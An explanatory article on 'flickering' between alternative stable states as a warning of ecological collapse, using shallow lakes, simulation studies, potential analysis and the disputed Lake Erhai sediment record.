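# Flickering between alternative stable states as a warning of approaching collapse

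## What flickering is and how it differs from slowing down

Flickering is when a system switches repeatedly between two stable states before settling in one of them. For example, a shallow lake among farms might have clear water and a plant-covered bottom for decades, then turn green and murky one summer. The next year it is clear again, then murky for two summers, then clear once more. Finally it turns murky and stays that way, even after the farmers upstream cut back on fertiliser. Ecologists and climate scientists have proposed that this switching is a warning that the lasting change is near. The word comes from climate research, where abrupt jumps in Greenland ice cores suggested a "flickering switch". Researchers have since looked for the pattern in lake mud, satellite maps of tropical trees and traces of ancient monsoons. In AI models, a behaviour can turn up in one training run and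 not in the next, which at least looks similar.

A few murky summers don't necessarily mean that the lake is approaching collapse. It might turn murky whenever a wet spring washes soil off the fields and stay clear whenever the spring is dry. The murky summers are a warning only if the lake has two stable states and the clear one is getting easier to leave.

### One lake, two states

Alternative stable states are two or more conditions in which a system can persist under the same external circumstances. Shallow lakes are the textbook case, with one state clear and full of underwater plants and the other turbid (cloudy) and full of algae. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) explains how each state maintains the conditions it needs to persist. Plants draw nutrients out of the water, hold the sediment down and shelter *Daphnia*, the water fleas that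 graze on algae, from fish. This keeps the water clear, which lets in the light the plants need. Once the plants are gone, fish eat the *Daphnia*, the algae grow without much grazing, and the fish stir up mud as they search the bottom for food.

Three assumptions in their account explain why a lake can have two states at the same nutrient level: nutrients make water more turbid, plants make it less turbid, and plants disappear once turbidity passes a critical level. At low nutrient levels, the water is clear enough for plants to establish themselves even where none grow yet, so the lake is clear. At the highest levels, the water is too turbid for plants even with their clearing effect. In between, the water is clear enough for plants only if they are already there, so the lake can be in either state, depending on its history.

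The nutrient input is the driver, the slowly changing outside condition that alters the stability of the states. Storms, heatwaves and sudden fish deaths are noise, meaning short, irregular disturbances to the lake. This distinction only works if the driver is outside the system or changes slowly compared with it, as Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) explain in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*. They also warn against taking the word "stable" literally. Populations rise and fall with the seasons and the weather, and many would probably fluctuate even in constant conditions, so a stable state is a range within which the lake keeps changing.

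Ecologists usually picture a lake with two stable states as a ball in a landscape with two valleys. The ball's position is the lake's present condition. One valley is the clear state, the other is the turbid state, and the ridge between them is the boundary. Each side of the ridge is a basin of attraction, the set of conditions from which the lake returns to that side's state. Beisner (2003) uses this picture to distinguish two ways of changing state, pushing the ball over the ridge and reshaping the landscape under it. Noise pushes the ball, and the driver reshapes the landscape.

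Lake managers sometimes disturb a lake on purpose to change its state. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) reports that temporarily reducing the fish stock can often switch a turbid lake to a stable clear state. The water stays clear after the fish return, provided that the nutrient level is not too high. This lasting effect of a temporary disturbance would be hard to explain if the lake had only one stable state.

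As nutrients (the driver) accumulate, the clear valley shrinks but its lowest point hardly moves, so the water looks about as clear as before even though a smaller push would now carry the lake over the ridge. The valley eventually disappears when the driver reaches a value called the tipping point, beyond which the lake turns turbid without any push.

Lowering the nutrients to just below the tipping point does not undo the change, because the ball now lies in the turbid valley, which still exists. The nutrients have to fall much further, until that valley disappears too. This difference between the nutrient levels at which collapse and recovery happen is called hysteresis. In Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, stoneworts, a group of underwater plants, collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. Scheffer and colleagues show that they recovered only at substantially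 lower phosphorus levels than those at which they had collapsed.

Deep lakes may instead respond to nutrients smoothly, or steeply but without a second stable state or hysteresis. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) reports that field studies of shallow lakes in Europe and North America generally support the two-state account, but that some ecologists attribute the observed shifts to outside disturbances or to slow, temporary phases that only look permanent.

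### Small pushes and large ones

Critical slowing down is the better known of the two warnings. As the system nears the tipping point, the valley floor usually flattens, so the ball takes longer to roll back after a small disturbance. An ecologist can measure this directly by disturbing the system slightly and timing its recovery, but more often has only a series of past measurements. In such a series, slowing down makes each value more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation) and widens the swings (rising variance), because each new disturbance arrives before the effect of the last has faded.

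Slowing down is visible only if the system stays in its original state almost until the collapse, so the noise has to be weak. Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013), in *Flickering as an early warning signal*, point out that many of the demonstrations come from controlled experiments with hardly any noise, including one in which experimenters slowly pushed a plankton culture towards collapse. They suspect that a gradual slowdown may be the exception in nature, where most systems face much stronger disturbances.

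Larger disturbances produce flickering. A violent storm can push the lake over the ridge while the clear valley still exists and the tipping point is a long way off. The lake then stays turbid until another large disturbance pushes it back. As nutrients rise and the clear valley shrinks, it takes less and less force to push the lake out of it. The lake may also cross over and never return, so the lasting change can come before the tipping point. An ecologist waiting for a steady slowdown may never see one, since the lake seldom stays near the bottom of a single valley long enough for it to show.

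Slowing down shows that the present state is weakening, but not what might replace it. *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, 2013) showed that the same signs can appear before a change that involves no sudden collapse, so they do not establish that a second state exists. A flickering lake, however, has already been in the other state, perhaps several times. Measurements taken during those periods show roughly what the lake would be like if it stayed turbid, and researchers can estimate the sizes of the two basins of attraction from the time the lake spends in each state.

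In practice, flickering and slowing down can be hard to tell apart. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) simulated both routes to collapse in one model of a grazed resource. Variance rises in either case, and so can skewness, the lopsidedness of the measurements. In the simulated lake that Dakos and colleagues studied in 2013, autocorrelation also rose with flickering. An increase in any of these figures is therefore a reason to look more closely, but measurements that gather around two separate values are better evidence of flickering.

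There is some disagreement about what flickering implies. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) ties it to systems approaching a tipping point, on the grounds that flickering requires two basins, which are absent when noise alone causes the change of state. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of such a change, in which noise pushes the system across a boundary into another basin. It also fits poorly with the earlier simulations, in which the lake flickered while nutrient input stayed constant and only the noise grew stronger. Flickering is evidence of a second basin, but showing that the driver is approaching a tipping point requires separate evidence.

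A system can also collapse without showing these warning signs. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe two routes to collapse on which slowing down gives no warning. A driver can change too fast for the system to keep up, or a single enormous shock, such as a vast forest fire, can push the system into the other state at once. Flickering would not warn of the fire either, because the system crosses only once. Recovery can even get faster as collapse approaches, with variance and autocorrelation falling, if the driver narrows the valley and steepens its walls.

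### Two peaks are not yet switching

Much of the evidence for alternative stable states consists of bimodal distributions. A distribution shows how often each value occurs in a set of measurements, and it is bimodal if it has two separate peaks. Suppose a team measures the clarity of two hundred lakes, each once, and finds many very clear lakes, many very murky ones and few in between. This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the peaks correspond to the two valleys and the gap to the ridge.

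Scheffer and Carpenter give two reasons why two peaks in the data may not mean there are alternative stable states. First, the driver itself may have two peaks. For example, if half the lakes lie in forest and half among fertilised fields, the water will fall into two groups even though each lake has only one possible state. Second, the lakes may respond very steeply to nutrients around some threshold, so that few have middling clarity even though there is only one state for each nutrient level. The opposite error is just as possible, because statistical tests for several peaks need a lot of data. With the small data sets common in ecology, they will often favour one peak when there are really two.

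Even if both states are real, a survey that visits each lake once can't record a lake switching between them. Two hundred lakes that had never switched states could produce the same two peaks. Treating such a survey as a stand-in for the history of one lake is called space-for-time substitution, and Paige and colleagues set out the conditions for it. The lakes must have similar environments, the sample must include lakes from both basins, and each lake must have had time to settle. Real landscapes often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Even when all three hold, the peaks show where the two states lie but not whether any lake has crossed between them.

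Repeated measurements of a single lake are better, but a histogram of them ignores their order. Fifty clear years followed by fifty turbid ones give the same two peaks as a hundred years of alternation, so the sequence of years is needed to tell whether the lake flickered or changed only once.

### Three questions to put to every case

The clearest test for two stable states is an experiment that holds the environment constant, starts the system from different points and checks whether it ends up in different conditions that last. This is rarely feasible with whole lakes, so hysteresis and the lasting effect of temporary fish removals are important evidence. Scheffer and Carpenter conclude that observation alone can give good indications but never proof. Nor does a long-lasting condition prove that a state is stable. They give the example of marine animals that settle on a surface in one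 mass event and hold it until they die of old age. Unless a new generation takes over the same surface, the animals are a single long-lived cohort rather than a stable state.

Showing that a lake flickers between stable states requires following that same lake and measuring it often enough to detect the switches. If each layer of mud at the bottom mixes the remains of ten years, a few turbid summers among the clear ones produce an intermediate value that the lake itself may never have had. The switches also have to do more than track changes in outside conditions. A lake that turns murky in every wet year and clears in every dry one is following the rain, and would do so even if it had only one stable state.

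Changes in residence time, the average time a system stays in one state before noise carries it to the other, can show whether the balance is shifting towards the new state. In a lake that flickers between clear and turbid water, a driver that weakens the clear state makes the clear spells shorter and the turbid ones longer. If only the weather has become rougher, the lake switches more often in both directions, and neither state is necessarily becoming more dominant. A lake can also switch back and forth for a very long time with no trend, in which case the flickering is real but does not signal a coming collapse. Even a definite trend towards the turbid state would not show when the collapse will happen, because the last crossing looks like any other in the year it occurs.

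## A simulated lake pushed towards collapse

In a real lake, nobody knows beforehand whether a second state exists or how far away the tipping point is. A modeller who simulates a lake knows both, and can check which measurements would have warned of the collapse. Dakos and colleagues did this in their 2013 study of flickering. Their model follows a single quantity, the concentration of phosphorus in the water, with a single equation:

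dP = (a − sP + r P⁸/(P⁸ + 1)) dt + σP dW

P is the phosphorus concentration and dP is its change over a short time dt. The first term in the brackets, a, is the driver, the phosphorus that washes in from the surrounding land. The second term, sP, is the phosphorus that sinks into the sediment or flows out of the lake, and it grows with the amount in the water. The third term is the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water, at a rate that cannot exceed r. Because of the eighth power, this release rises steeply as P passes 1. It is 0.4% of its maximum when P is 0.5, half when P is 1, and 96% when P is 1.5.

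The last term is the noise. dW is a random push, independent of earlier ones, and σ sets its strength. Multiplying by P makes the pushes larger when the lake holds more phosphorus.

The release term gives the lake two stable states. When the lake has little phosphorus, its sediment releases almost none and the concentration stays low. When the lake has a lot, the sediment releases nearly the maximum amount and the concentration stays high. The low state corresponds to clear water and the high state to turbid water, although the model has no plants or fish in it. If s and r are both 1, the two-state range starts at an input of about 0.389, which matches the figure Dakos and colleagues report, and the clear state disappears at about 0.66. Halfway between, at an input of 0.525, the lake can settle at a concentration of about 0.53 or about 1.48, with the threshold between the two states at 0.98.

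### More phosphorus or rougher weather

Each run began with a clear lake. Over 2,000 time steps, the input rose steadily from 0.25, where only the clear state exists, to 0.75, where only the turbid state does. With weak noise (σ = 0.05), the lake stayed close to the clear state until it was almost at the tipping point, which is the slowing-down route to collapse. With strong noise (σ = 0.25), the lake began crossing the ridge much earlier. Dakos and colleagues call this driver-mediated flickering, because the crossings become more likely as the rising input shrinks the clear valley.

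In other runs, nutrient input stayed at 0.525 while the noise level σ rose from 0.05 to 0.5, again over 2,000 steps. Dakos and colleagues call the result noise-mediated flickering. The tipping point came no closer, and the flickering would stop if the noise weakened.

Dakos and colleagues repeated each experiment 200 times. In every run, they slid a 200-point window along the series and calculated three indicators within it: the standard deviation (the spread of the values), the lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between neighbouring values) and the skewness (the asymmetry of the distribution). A window this short can track changes in the lake, but it makes the results more erratic.

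### What the three indicators do

With weak noise, all three indicators rose before the collapse. In the driver-mediated runs, flickering started at around step 800, when the input was about 0.45 and the tipping point was still some 800 steps away. Across the 200 runs, the standard deviation had clearly risen before flickering began, but autocorrelation and skewness had hardly changed. All three climbed steeply once the lake was flickering. After the clear state disappeared and the lake fluctuated only around the turbid state, the standard deviation fell back, autocorrelation dropped sharply and skewness returned to nearly zero.

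Much of this follows from how the lake divides its time between the two states. Suppose it is turbid for a fraction p of the window, and the states differ in phosphorus by D. Switching then adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Ten turbid values out of 200 add 0.0475D², and a hundred add 0.25D², the most that switching can add. Skewness is high when a few turbid values form a long tail, and disappears when the lake spends equal time in each state. It should therefore start to fall while variance is still rising, as it did in the simulations. Autocorrelation is high during flickering because a lake that is turbid at one step is usually still turbid at the next, although sampling too infrequent to catch whole spells can reverse this.

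The same arithmetic explains why a falling standard deviation does not necessarily mean that a system is recovering. In the grazed resource that Dakos and colleagues simulated in 2012, the standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 of 10,000 and then declined. It declined because the resource was by then spending so much time in the overexploited state that few values from the old state remained.

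In the noise-mediated runs, the standard deviation rose from the beginning, as it must when the noise is growing. Autocorrelation stayed almost flat until around step 500, when σ had reached 0.16 and the noise could push the lake to the ridge. It then rose along with the standard deviation and skewness. As the noise grew further, autocorrelation fell again, while the standard deviation kept rising and skewness stayed high.

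These are patterns across 200 runs, but a lake manager has the equivalent of only one. In a single run, crossings happen at random times. One window may contain no turbid spell and the next a long one, so autocorrelation and skewness jump when a spell enters the window and again when it leaves. Only the standard deviation changed regularly enough in single runs to be much use, but it rose in all three experiments, so it could not be used to tell them apart.

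Looking at several indicators together helps somewhat, for instance if skewness starts to fall while variance is still rising. The noise in real lakes makes even this harder to interpret. The simulated pushes were independent of one another, but wet months tend to follow wet months, which can raise a lake's autocorrelation without any change in its stability.

A similar difficulty appears in a model of a gene that switches itself on. *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (Sharma, Dutta and Gupta, 2015) uses an equation of the same form as the lake's, with protein in place of phosphorus and an exponent of 2 instead of 8. Warnings in variance and autocorrelation were easier to detect when a changing driver caused the shift than when noise alone did. How well these indicators worked also depended on the type of noise.

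### Turning a histogram into a landscape

The indicators reduce each window to a single number. Researchers can use the full distribution of a flickering lake's measurements to reconstruct the whole landscape of valleys and ridges. Its formal name is the potential, written V. The method is easiest to derive for additive noise, meaning noise of the same strength everywhere. The system then follows

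dx = −V′(x) dt + σ dW

where V′ is the slope of the potential, so that without noise the system always moves downhill.

Let p(x) be the probability density, which shows how often the system is found near each value x over a long period. Two flows shape it. The slope carries the system downhill, which gives a flow of −V′(x)p(x). The noise spreads it from frequently visited values towards rarely visited ones, which gives a flow of −(σ²/2)p′(x). Once the density has stopped changing, the two flows cancel at every point:

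V′(x)p(x) + (σ²/2)p′(x) = 0

Dividing by p(x) gives p′/p = −2V′/σ². The left-hand side is the slope of log p, so integrating both sides gives

p(x) ∝ exp(−2V(x)/σ²)

or, the other way round, V(x) = −(σ²/2) log p(x) plus a constant. A peak in the measurements is a valley in the potential, and a gap between peaks is a ridge. An unknown σ affects only the estimated heights and depths, so a researcher can locate the valleys without knowing how strong the noise is.

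Livina, Kwasniok and Lenton (2010), in *Potential analysis reveals changing number of climate states*, turned this relation into a method for counting states. They take the measurements within a window of time and smooth their histogram into a continuous density. The negative logarithm of this density gives a rough potential, to which they fit polynomials of order 2, 4, 6 and so on. A second-order polynomial has one valley and a fourth-order one can have two. They stop when the fitted curve would turn downwards at its far ends, since the system could then run off to infinity, and they keep the last curve before that.

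They count one state, plus another for every two inflection points, the places where the curve switches between bending upwards and bending downwards. Finally, they slide the window along the record and repeat the whole procedure with windows of different lengths.

They tested the method on artificial data from potentials with one, two, three and four valleys. It generally recovered the right number, with occasional errors in the shortest windows. Windows of about 400 points were enough. Whether that many points is enough depends on the time they cover, because neighbouring measurements resemble one another, and measurements from a lake that never left its first state would contain no information about the second. The 400 points spanned 20 time units, about seven times the average wait between jumps.

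### False valleys

Potential analysis can also find states that do not exist. A short window may contain a chance cluster of values that looks like a small peak. The counting rule adds to this risk by treating a flat shoulder on the side of a valley as a state, even if the system would not stay there. Livina and colleagues chose this rule because it detects changes in the number of states sooner.

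Trends can also distort the number of states detected. When Dakos and colleagues applied the method in 2012 to a simulated resource that was slowing down but had not yet collapsed, they often detected two states in the longer windows. A likely reason is that the resource declined gradually within each window, which spreads the values out even if the system has only one state at a time. Livina and colleagues suspected that a trend had also affected a window of their ice-core data in which they detected four states.

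In the simulated lake, potential analysis worked better than the indicators. During driver-mediated flickering, it located the clear state accurately and showed the lake visiting a second one. But it did so only when the lake was well inside the two-state range, and Dakos and colleagues already knew which two states to look for. During noise-mediated flickering, the method produced many extra valleys. One way to recognise them is that they did not persist from one part of the series to the next. Another is to simulate a system with only one state and see how often the analysis finds two.

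The derivation above also assumed additive noise, but the lake's noise grows with its phosphorus, which changes where the peaks lie. The bracketed part of the lake equation, f(P), is the change the lake would undergo without noise. The steady density p(P) then satisfies f(P)p(P) = ½ d(σ²P²p(P))/dP. At a peak the slope of p is zero, so f(P) = σ²P, whereas the stable states are where f(P) = 0.

For this lake, noise shifts the peaks as much as raising the loss rate s by σ² would. At σ = 0.05, the shift is negligible. At σ = 0.25, with an input of 0.525 and s and r both equal to 1, the turbid peak moves from 1.48 to about 1.36 and the clear one from 0.53 to about 0.50. Once σ exceeds about 0.34, the turbid peak disappears. The noise-free equation still has two stable values, but the distribution of values in even an endless record of the lake would have a single peak.

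Ghosh, Pal and Bose (2012), in *Noise-induced Regime Shifts*, found a similar displacement in a model of grazed vegetation. The peaks coincided with the stable states when the noise was additive, but not when it depended on the amount of vegetation. The size of the displacement depends on exactly how the noise enters the equation, which is seldom known for a real lake.

### How long each stay lasts

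A landscape also determines residence times. The formula for them goes back to the physicist Hendrik Kramers, who was studying how particles escape over an energy barrier. For additive noise, the average time a system takes to leave a valley is

T ≈ 2π / √(V″(x₀) |V″(x₁)|) × exp(2ΔV/σ²)

where x₀ is the valley floor, x₁ is the top of the ridge, V″ is the curvature of the potential at each, and ΔV is the height of the ridge above the floor. The escape rate is 1/T.

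Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the proofs of the formula and explains the exponential intuitively. Noise repeatedly pushes the system towards the ridge, and each time the system has the same small chance of crossing, roughly exp(−2ΔV/σ²). The average number of attempts needed to cross is one divided by that chance.

A simple potential with two valleys shows what this means in numbers:

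V = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx

The left valley is the old state, the right valley is the new one, and h is the driver. At h = 0 the valleys are mirror images, with floors at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0 that rises 0.25 above them. The curvature is 2 at the floors and −1 at the ridge. With σ = 0.35, the formula gives 4.44 × exp(4.08), so the lake stays in each valley for about 263 time units on average.

Raising h to 0.1 tilts the landscape to the right. The ridge is now 0.158 above the old state and 0.357 above the new one. Stays in the old state shorten to about 65 time units and stays in the new state lengthen to about 1,440, so the system spends about 96% of its time in the new state. This happens when the driver has gone only about a quarter of the way to the tipping point, since the old valley does not disappear until h reaches about 0.385.

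The same thing happens in the grazing model. Its vegetation has two possible states while the maximum grazing rate is between 1.788 and 2.604. Ghosh and colleagues found that, with the weakest noise they tried, the vegetation spends equal time in each state at a rate of about 2.36. At higher rates it is mostly in the collapsed state, even before the tipping point at 2.604.

The number of switches is a poor guide to how far the change has gone. In the two-valley example, the system crosses the ridge about 38 times in 10,000 time units at h = 0 but about 13 times at h = 0.1. Flickering is most frequent when the two states are evenly balanced and becomes rarer as the new one takes over, so a drop in switching could be mistaken for a return to the old state.

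Residence times are also very sensitive to noise, because σ² is inside the exponential. At h = 0, lowering σ from 0.35 to 0.30 lengthens the average stay from 263 to about 1,150 time units, and lowering it to 0.25 gives about 13,200. Raising σ to 0.43 shortens the average stay to about 66, almost exactly the length that the tilt produced in the old state. An observer could therefore tell the two causes apart only from the stays in the new state.

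Measuring the average stay in each state takes a long record. Berglund notes that, for weak noise, the time to escape follows an exponential distribution, so a lake that has been clear for fifty years is no more likely to turn turbid soon than one that cleared last year. Individual stays also vary by as much as their average length, so four turbid spells give the average turbid stay only to within about half its value. If the driver changes noticeably over those four spells, there is no single average to estimate.

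The formula also works only when escapes are rare enough for the system to settle in a valley before it leaves. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains that once the barrier is no larger than the noise (in the notation here, 2ΔV/σ² is about 1 or less), the escape time depends on where the system started and no single rate exists.

The strongly disturbed lake is partly in this position. Its noise becomes additive when phosphorus is put on a logarithmic scale, so the same exponent can be calculated. With an input of 0.525, σ = 0.25 and s and r again equal to 1, the exponent is about 2.9 for leaving the clear state but 0.6 for leaving the turbid one. The lake visits the turbid state, but at this stage it leaves too quickly for the turbid residence time to be very meaningful.

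Curvature matters too, though less than the height of the ridge. If a driver halves a valley's width without making it shallower, the curvatures become four times as large, so the system escapes four times as fast. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) simulated this in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, using an animal population that was losing territory and would die out if its numbers fell below a threshold. Variance and autocorrelation both dropped by more than half as the territory shrank. Someone looking for slowing down would have taken this as a sign of growing stability, but all 5,000 simulated populations died out within 871 time units.

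### Testing for two sets of rules

Threshold autoregressive models use the order of the measurements within a window, which potential analysis ignores. An ordinary autoregressive model predicts each value from the few values before it, with the same coefficients throughout. A threshold model has one set of coefficients for values above a threshold and another for values below it, and estimates the threshold from the data. If the threshold model fits much better than the ordinary one, the system probably behaves differently on the two sides of the threshold.

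In 2012, Dakos and colleagues fitted such a model to 500 points from the part of their grazed-resource simulation in which the resource was flickering between states. Versions that used one, two or three preceding values all did significantly better than a single set of coefficients, and the three-value version fitted best. The method can also allow for measurement error, which is useful with field data. A good fit supports the case for two states but doesn't prove it, because a system with one stable state could also respond differently to high and low values. Dakos and colleagues also say that neither this method nor potential analysis is strictly an early warning, because the system has to have switched already.

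### When neighbouring waters are connected

The simulated lake has the same concentration everywhere, whereas a large real lake has bays and basins that exchange water. Dakos and colleagues made a preliminary study of a spatial model with many connected patches. When the connections were strong, individual patches did not flicker, plausibly because exchange with clear neighbours pulls a turbid patch back before it can settle. Strong disturbances instead made the patches shift together. When the connections were weak, individual patches flickered and the whole system changed gradually. A lack of flickering at one monitoring station in a well-mixed lake would therefore not mean that the lake was safe. In the spatial simulations, however, measurements from many patches could show clearer trends in the indicators, and a clearer potential, than a series from a single place.

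## Lake Erhai and the dispute over its sediment record

Few lakes have water measurements going back a century, so researchers use sediment, which often goes back that far, to study whether a lake flickered before it collapsed. A much-discussed case is Lake Erhai in Yunnan, southwest China, which is up to about 21 metres deep. Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition*, reported that signs of flickering began 10 to 30 years before the lake became eutrophic (rich in nutrients and algae) in about 2001. The next year, three other researchers suggested that the team's data processing had produced these signs.

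### From mud to a single number

The evidence comes from fossil diatoms, single-celled algae whose glassy shells sink and survive in the mud. Different species thrive in different water, so the mix of shells in a layer serves as a proxy record of the lake's past condition. *Early warning of critical transitions in biodiversity from compositional disorder* (Doncaster, Alonso Chávez and colleagues, including Wang, 2016) describes how the team sampled Erhai. They took cores from the deepest part of the lake, cut them into half-centimetre sections and analysed sections one to two years apart. The record starts in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century.

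They dated the sections with two radioactive substances. Lead-210 occurs naturally and loses half its radioactivity about every 22 years. Less than 5% is left after a century, so the oldest dates are the least certain. Caesium-137 comes mostly from nuclear weapons tests. Its fallout peaked in 1963, which gives a fixed point for checking the lead-210 dates.

A sample can contain many diatom species, and Wang and colleagues reduced their abundances to a single score. The score is the sample's position on an axis of community composition, a line along which the samples differ strongly. At Erhai, the axis probably runs from the community before 2001 to the one after it. A score that moves towards the later values means that the diatoms briefly resembled those of the eutrophic lake, but not necessarily that the whole lake turned eutrophic. A dry year that favoured a few of the same species could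 have the same effect.

In this account, nutrients from the surrounding land are the slow driver, while droughts and changes in water level are the noise. Langdon, Dearing and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and anticipating tipping points in lake ecosystems*, describe a feedback that could give a lake this deep two stable states. Extra nutrients deplete oxygen in the bottom water, which increases the recycling of nutrients within the lake. The simulated lake has two states for a similar reason.

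### What changed before 2001

A break-point test, which looks for a date when the average of a series changes, put the shift in the diatoms at about 2001. Wang and colleagues calculated the usual indicators in a 59-year window that they slid along the record. Variance rose from about 1980, while autocorrelation and skewness fell. They found the same combination in a lake model. Slowing down should raise autocorrelation along with variance, so they concluded that flickering explained the record better.

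The fall in skewness is consistent with a lake spending increasingly equal amounts of time in two states, as in the simulations. However, skewness also falls when a few extreme values from early in the record drop out of the window.

Wang and colleagues also compared the distribution of scores for 1941–70 with that for 1971–2000. If the lake was flickering, the later distribution should be wider and include some scores close to the eutrophic state. But with one sample every year or two, each period provides only about 15 to 30 scores, and a second peak could consist of three or four unusual samples. Wang and colleagues say the data are too sparse for a full potential analysis. In Livina and colleagues' tests, that method worked with windows of about 400 points.

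The case also rests on the diatoms having been in different states at the same phosphorus level before and after the shift. Langdon and colleagues say that monitoring data from before and after 2001 made it possible to reconstruct the two stable states and the hysteresis between them. Two stable states could explain the difference, but so could a change in water level, temperature or fish between the two periods, or a lag in the diatoms' response to phosphorus. A stronger test would be to lower the phosphorus and look for a delayed recovery like Lake Veluwe's.

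Doncaster and colleagues were more cautious, writing that they had too little information on the drivers and too little evidence of hysteresis to identify the type of transition Erhai had undergone. Langdon and all three co-authors of the Langdon article also co-wrote this paper, which came out in the same year.

### What a 59-year window can date

If researchers assign each result to the last year of its window, the value for 1980 covers 1922 to 1980 and the value for 2000 covers 1942 to 2000, so the two windows share 39 years. A record that runs from the late nineteenth century to 2001 has room for only two windows that don't overlap. A smooth rise in variance over twenty years is therefore much weaker evidence than the same rise across twenty independent measurements would be.

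A sudden change can also look gradual. If the variance of the yearly scores tripled at the start of 1971, the window ending in 1980 would contain ten years of the new behaviour and 49 of the old, so its variance would be about 1.3 times the original. By the window ending in 2000, it would be about twice the original. The curve would climb steadily for thirty years even though the lake had changed only once. A single outlier from 1980 could also keep the variance high in every window up to the one ending in 2038.

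An increase from about 1980 shows that the samples entering the window were more unusual than the ones leaving it. It can't show whether the lake changed slowly or all at once, or whether it was still flickering in 1995. The date also depends on which point in the window researchers assign each result to. If they used the middle, the same rise would start in about 1951.

### Keeping every twentieth point

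Autocorrelation fell in the Erhai core, although it usually rises in a simulated lake that begins to flicker. Wang and colleagues suspected that the core was too coarse to show the rise. To test this, they kept every twentieth point of a simulated series and recalculated the indicators. Autocorrelation then fell instead of rising.

The effect of flickering on autocorrelation depends on the interval between measurements. Suppose a lake's turbid spells last five time steps on average and its clear spells fifteen. The switching then gives two measurements k steps apart a correlation of about exp(−k(1/5 + 1/15)). This is 0.77 for neighbouring steps but only 0.005 for steps twenty apart, by which time the lake has usually switched several times. Autocorrelation in a series of widely spaced samples can fall only if it was present to begin with, for instance because slow changes in nutrients linked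 even distant samples. Rapid switching then lowers the correlation by adding variation that has no such link.

Falling autocorrelation in a coarse record is therefore compatible with flickering, but it doesn't show that flickering occurred. Any growing source of variation that is uncorrelated between samples would also lower autocorrelation. Larger swings in water level could do this in a lake with only one stable state, and so could larger errors in counting the diatoms.

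Keeping every twentieth point also doesn't reproduce how a core forms, because each simulated point represents one moment, while a section of mud combines everything that settled over a year or more. In the example above, averaging over twenty steps retains only about 30% of the variance that the switching adds.

In *What is the robustness of early warning signals to temporal aggregation?*, Frossard, Saussereau and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of averaging by simulating a harvested population 200 times, with noise strong enough to make it flicker between two levels of abundance. They averaged the values over intervals of up to ten steps and calculated the indicators in ten non-overlapping blocks. The rise in standard deviation remained after averaging over five steps but not ten, while the rise in autocorrelation disappeared after averaging over just two. Skewness was unreliable even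 in the original data. These results support taking the rise in variance at Erhai seriously, but give little reason to rely on the changes in autocorrelation and skewness there.

### The objection and the reply

Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, proposed that the Erhai results may reflect the data processing more than the diatoms. They accepted that some records of past environments may show flickering before a shift, but questioned whether the diatom record from Lake Erhai does.

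Later papers cite the comment for two problems with sediment records. Frossard and colleagues cite it for the point that interpolation (estimating missing values from neighbouring ones) can distort the statistics of a series. Doncaster and colleagues cite it when explaining that the usual indicators need independent measurements at equal time intervals. Lake sediments often cannot provide these at high resolution, because the same thickness of mud represents more years in some parts of the core than in others.

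Interpolation could produce two of the three changes at Erhai even in a lake that had not changed. Suppose the diatom scores vary randomly from year to year, with constant variance and no correlation between one year and the next. The older samples are two years apart and the recent ones one year apart, so to get a value for every year, a researcher fills each gap in the older part with the average of the samples on either side.

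An average of two independent scores has half the variance of a single score, so the variance of the older part drops to 75% of its true value. Each filled-in value also resembles its neighbours, which gives the older part an autocorrelation of about 0.67. The recent part needs no filling, so its variance is correct and its autocorrelation is zero. As the window moves from the older part to the recent one, variance rises by a third and autocorrelation disappears. Real scores are not independent from year to year, so the effect would usually be weaker. The example can't show how much of the Erhai signal arose in this way, but it shows that variance can rise while autocorrelation falls without any flickering.

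Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2013) responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Wang et al. reply*, which Dakos and Scheffer also signed. Three of its authors returned to the question in Langdon's 2016 article, which reports that the 2001 shift appears whether or not the sediment samples are equally spaced. This is good evidence that uneven spacing did not create the shift. It is harder to make the same case for flickering, because variance and autocorrelation depend much more on the spacing than a lasting change in the average does.

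The article mentions increased variance a few decades before the shift, but not the falling autocorrelation and skewness that had pointed to flickering. It also says that researchers cannot yet identify early warning signals with confidence. Langdon had sounded more hopeful in a news release from WUN (2012), a network of universities, where he suggested looking for flickering in climate data to foresee crises.

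### Mixing and compaction

Even a carefully processed core can give misleading results, because the mud changes after it settles. Burrowing animals mix neighbouring layers, and the weight of new mud compresses the old. Taranu, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Can we detect ecosystem critical transitions and signals of changing resilience*, simulated both processes to see how they affect the indicators.

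They ran a phosphorus model much like the one for the simulated lake for 1,000 years with a slowly rising nutrient input, then took 400 years of annual values, 300 from before the lake became eutrophic and 100 from after. To imitate mixing, they replaced each annual layer with a weighted average of itself and the surrounding layers. To imitate compaction, they cut the record into one-centimetre slices that covered more years the deeper they lay, at rates based on real cores. Intermediate compaction reduced the 400 annual values to 57 slices, each covering about two years at the top of the core and nearly sixteen at the bottom. Strong compaction reduced them to 25.

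Mixing the sediment raised autocorrelation because neighbouring slices then shared some material, while compaction reduced it. In simulations of a lake that was slowing down, the increase in variance remained after both processes, at least in the run that Taranu and colleagues examined closely. Across 100 runs, however, neither variance nor autocorrelation rose consistently before the transition. In simulations of a flickering lake, variance rose before the shift, but the autocorrelation signal was mostly lost.

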